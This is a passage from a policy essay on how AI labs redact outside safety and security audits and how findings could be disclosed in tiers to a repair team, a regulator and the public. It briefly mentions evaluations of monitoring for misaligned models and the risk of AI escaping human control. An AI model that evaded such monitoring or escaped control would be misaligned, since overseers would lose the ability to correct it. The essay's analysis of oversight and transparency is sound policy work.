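| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

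The October review shows why the last column matters. Jurkovic and colleagues examined part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), using an internal version with material withheld from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read the review could therefore lower their opinion of the monitoring, even though the review could not include the examples.

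Anthropic gave up its veto under the terms it announced that month, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings. Three weeks later, METR revealed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

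Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may be a legitimate reason to withhold it, but it is different from keeping information from thieves. A security report should label the two reasons separately, because describing a weakness is mostly safe once the lab has fixed it, while a commercial secret may stay valuable for years.

A summary can also mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Labs could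 describe their security in a similarly misleading way, so the examiner should write the public summary.

If applied to a security audit, OpenAI's terms with Transluce would leave two larger gaps. First, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are often the models most worth stealing, so the same rule would prevent a security auditor from publishing findings about the most important weights. Second, Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps oversight but does not inform a regulator or the public.

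The other gap concerns information from staff. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This reasonably guards against rumours, but if an engineer describes an undocumented workaround, an auditor may be unable to prove it another way.

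*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Transluce's announcement gives no maximum delay. A security audit would need one, because otherwise the lab could hold back bad findings for as long as it left the problems unfixed.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on evaluators' private judgement. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards this way, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Her argument applies less strongly to much of security. If the rules of a test are public, "the team reached the marker file" is a clear result even if the team's route isn't published. But an examiner's opinion that a lab could keep out a foreign intelligence service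 is much closer to the judgement she worries about.

### One finding, three versions

Suppose an examiner discovers that 40 engineers can read a backup copy of the weights without a second person's approval, which breaks the lab's own rule. The gap has existed for seven months, but the lab has access logs for only the last three. The lab blocks access the same day and promises a permanent repair by 31 March. It could share the finding as follows:

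| Reader | What the reader gets | What the reader can conclude | What the reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair team and examiner, on the lab's premises | The server, accounts and logs, and the steps needed to read the weights | How to close the gap and test the repair | Whether anyone copied the weights in the four months without logs |
| Regulator | A page giving the broken rule, the number of people with access, the dates, the missing logs and the repair plan, but no server or account names | The lab broke its rule and could have missed a theft; a follow-up inspection may be necessary | Whether the page is accurate, unless an inspector checks the full file |
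| Public | "One serious finding about access to weights. Temporary protection in place. Repair due 31 March." | An examiner found a serious weakness; later, whether the lab met its date | What the weakness was, whether anyone used it, or whether the lab could stop a state attacker |

The lab could alter the full file after the examiner leaves. An inspector could detect this if the examiner had sent the regulator a hash of the file on the day it was finished.

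The regulator also needs to check that the examiner's summaries are fair. Suppose an audit produces 30 findings and the examiner has understated three of them. An inspector who compares five randomly chosen full files with their summaries has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three. With ten files, the chance is 72%. Inspectors should make these comparisons on the lab's premises, so that the regulator never builds a collection like CISA's.

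The public version carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it that a weakness exists and how long they may have to find it. The examiner should confirm that the temporary protection works before publication. If the lab hasn't put protection in place within, say, 30 days, the regulator could publish only that the lab has an overdue security finding, and restrict the lab's use of the affected systems.

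Ratings need definitions that the lab can't negotiate. The NRC's label of "very low significance" for failed mock attacks shows how little a rating can convey. For labs, a finding could be rated "serious" if one person acting alone could have copied the weights. The backup server would meet that definition even if nobody had abused it.

The public may learn more from when findings are repaired than from how they are rated. A lab that repairs four serious findings within two weeks is probably taking more care than one that twice misses the deadline for repairing a single serious finding, although the first lab looks worse if readers only count findings. Once an examiner has confirmed a repair and checked that no other system has the same weakness, the regulator could publish a fuller account so that other labs can look for the same mistake.
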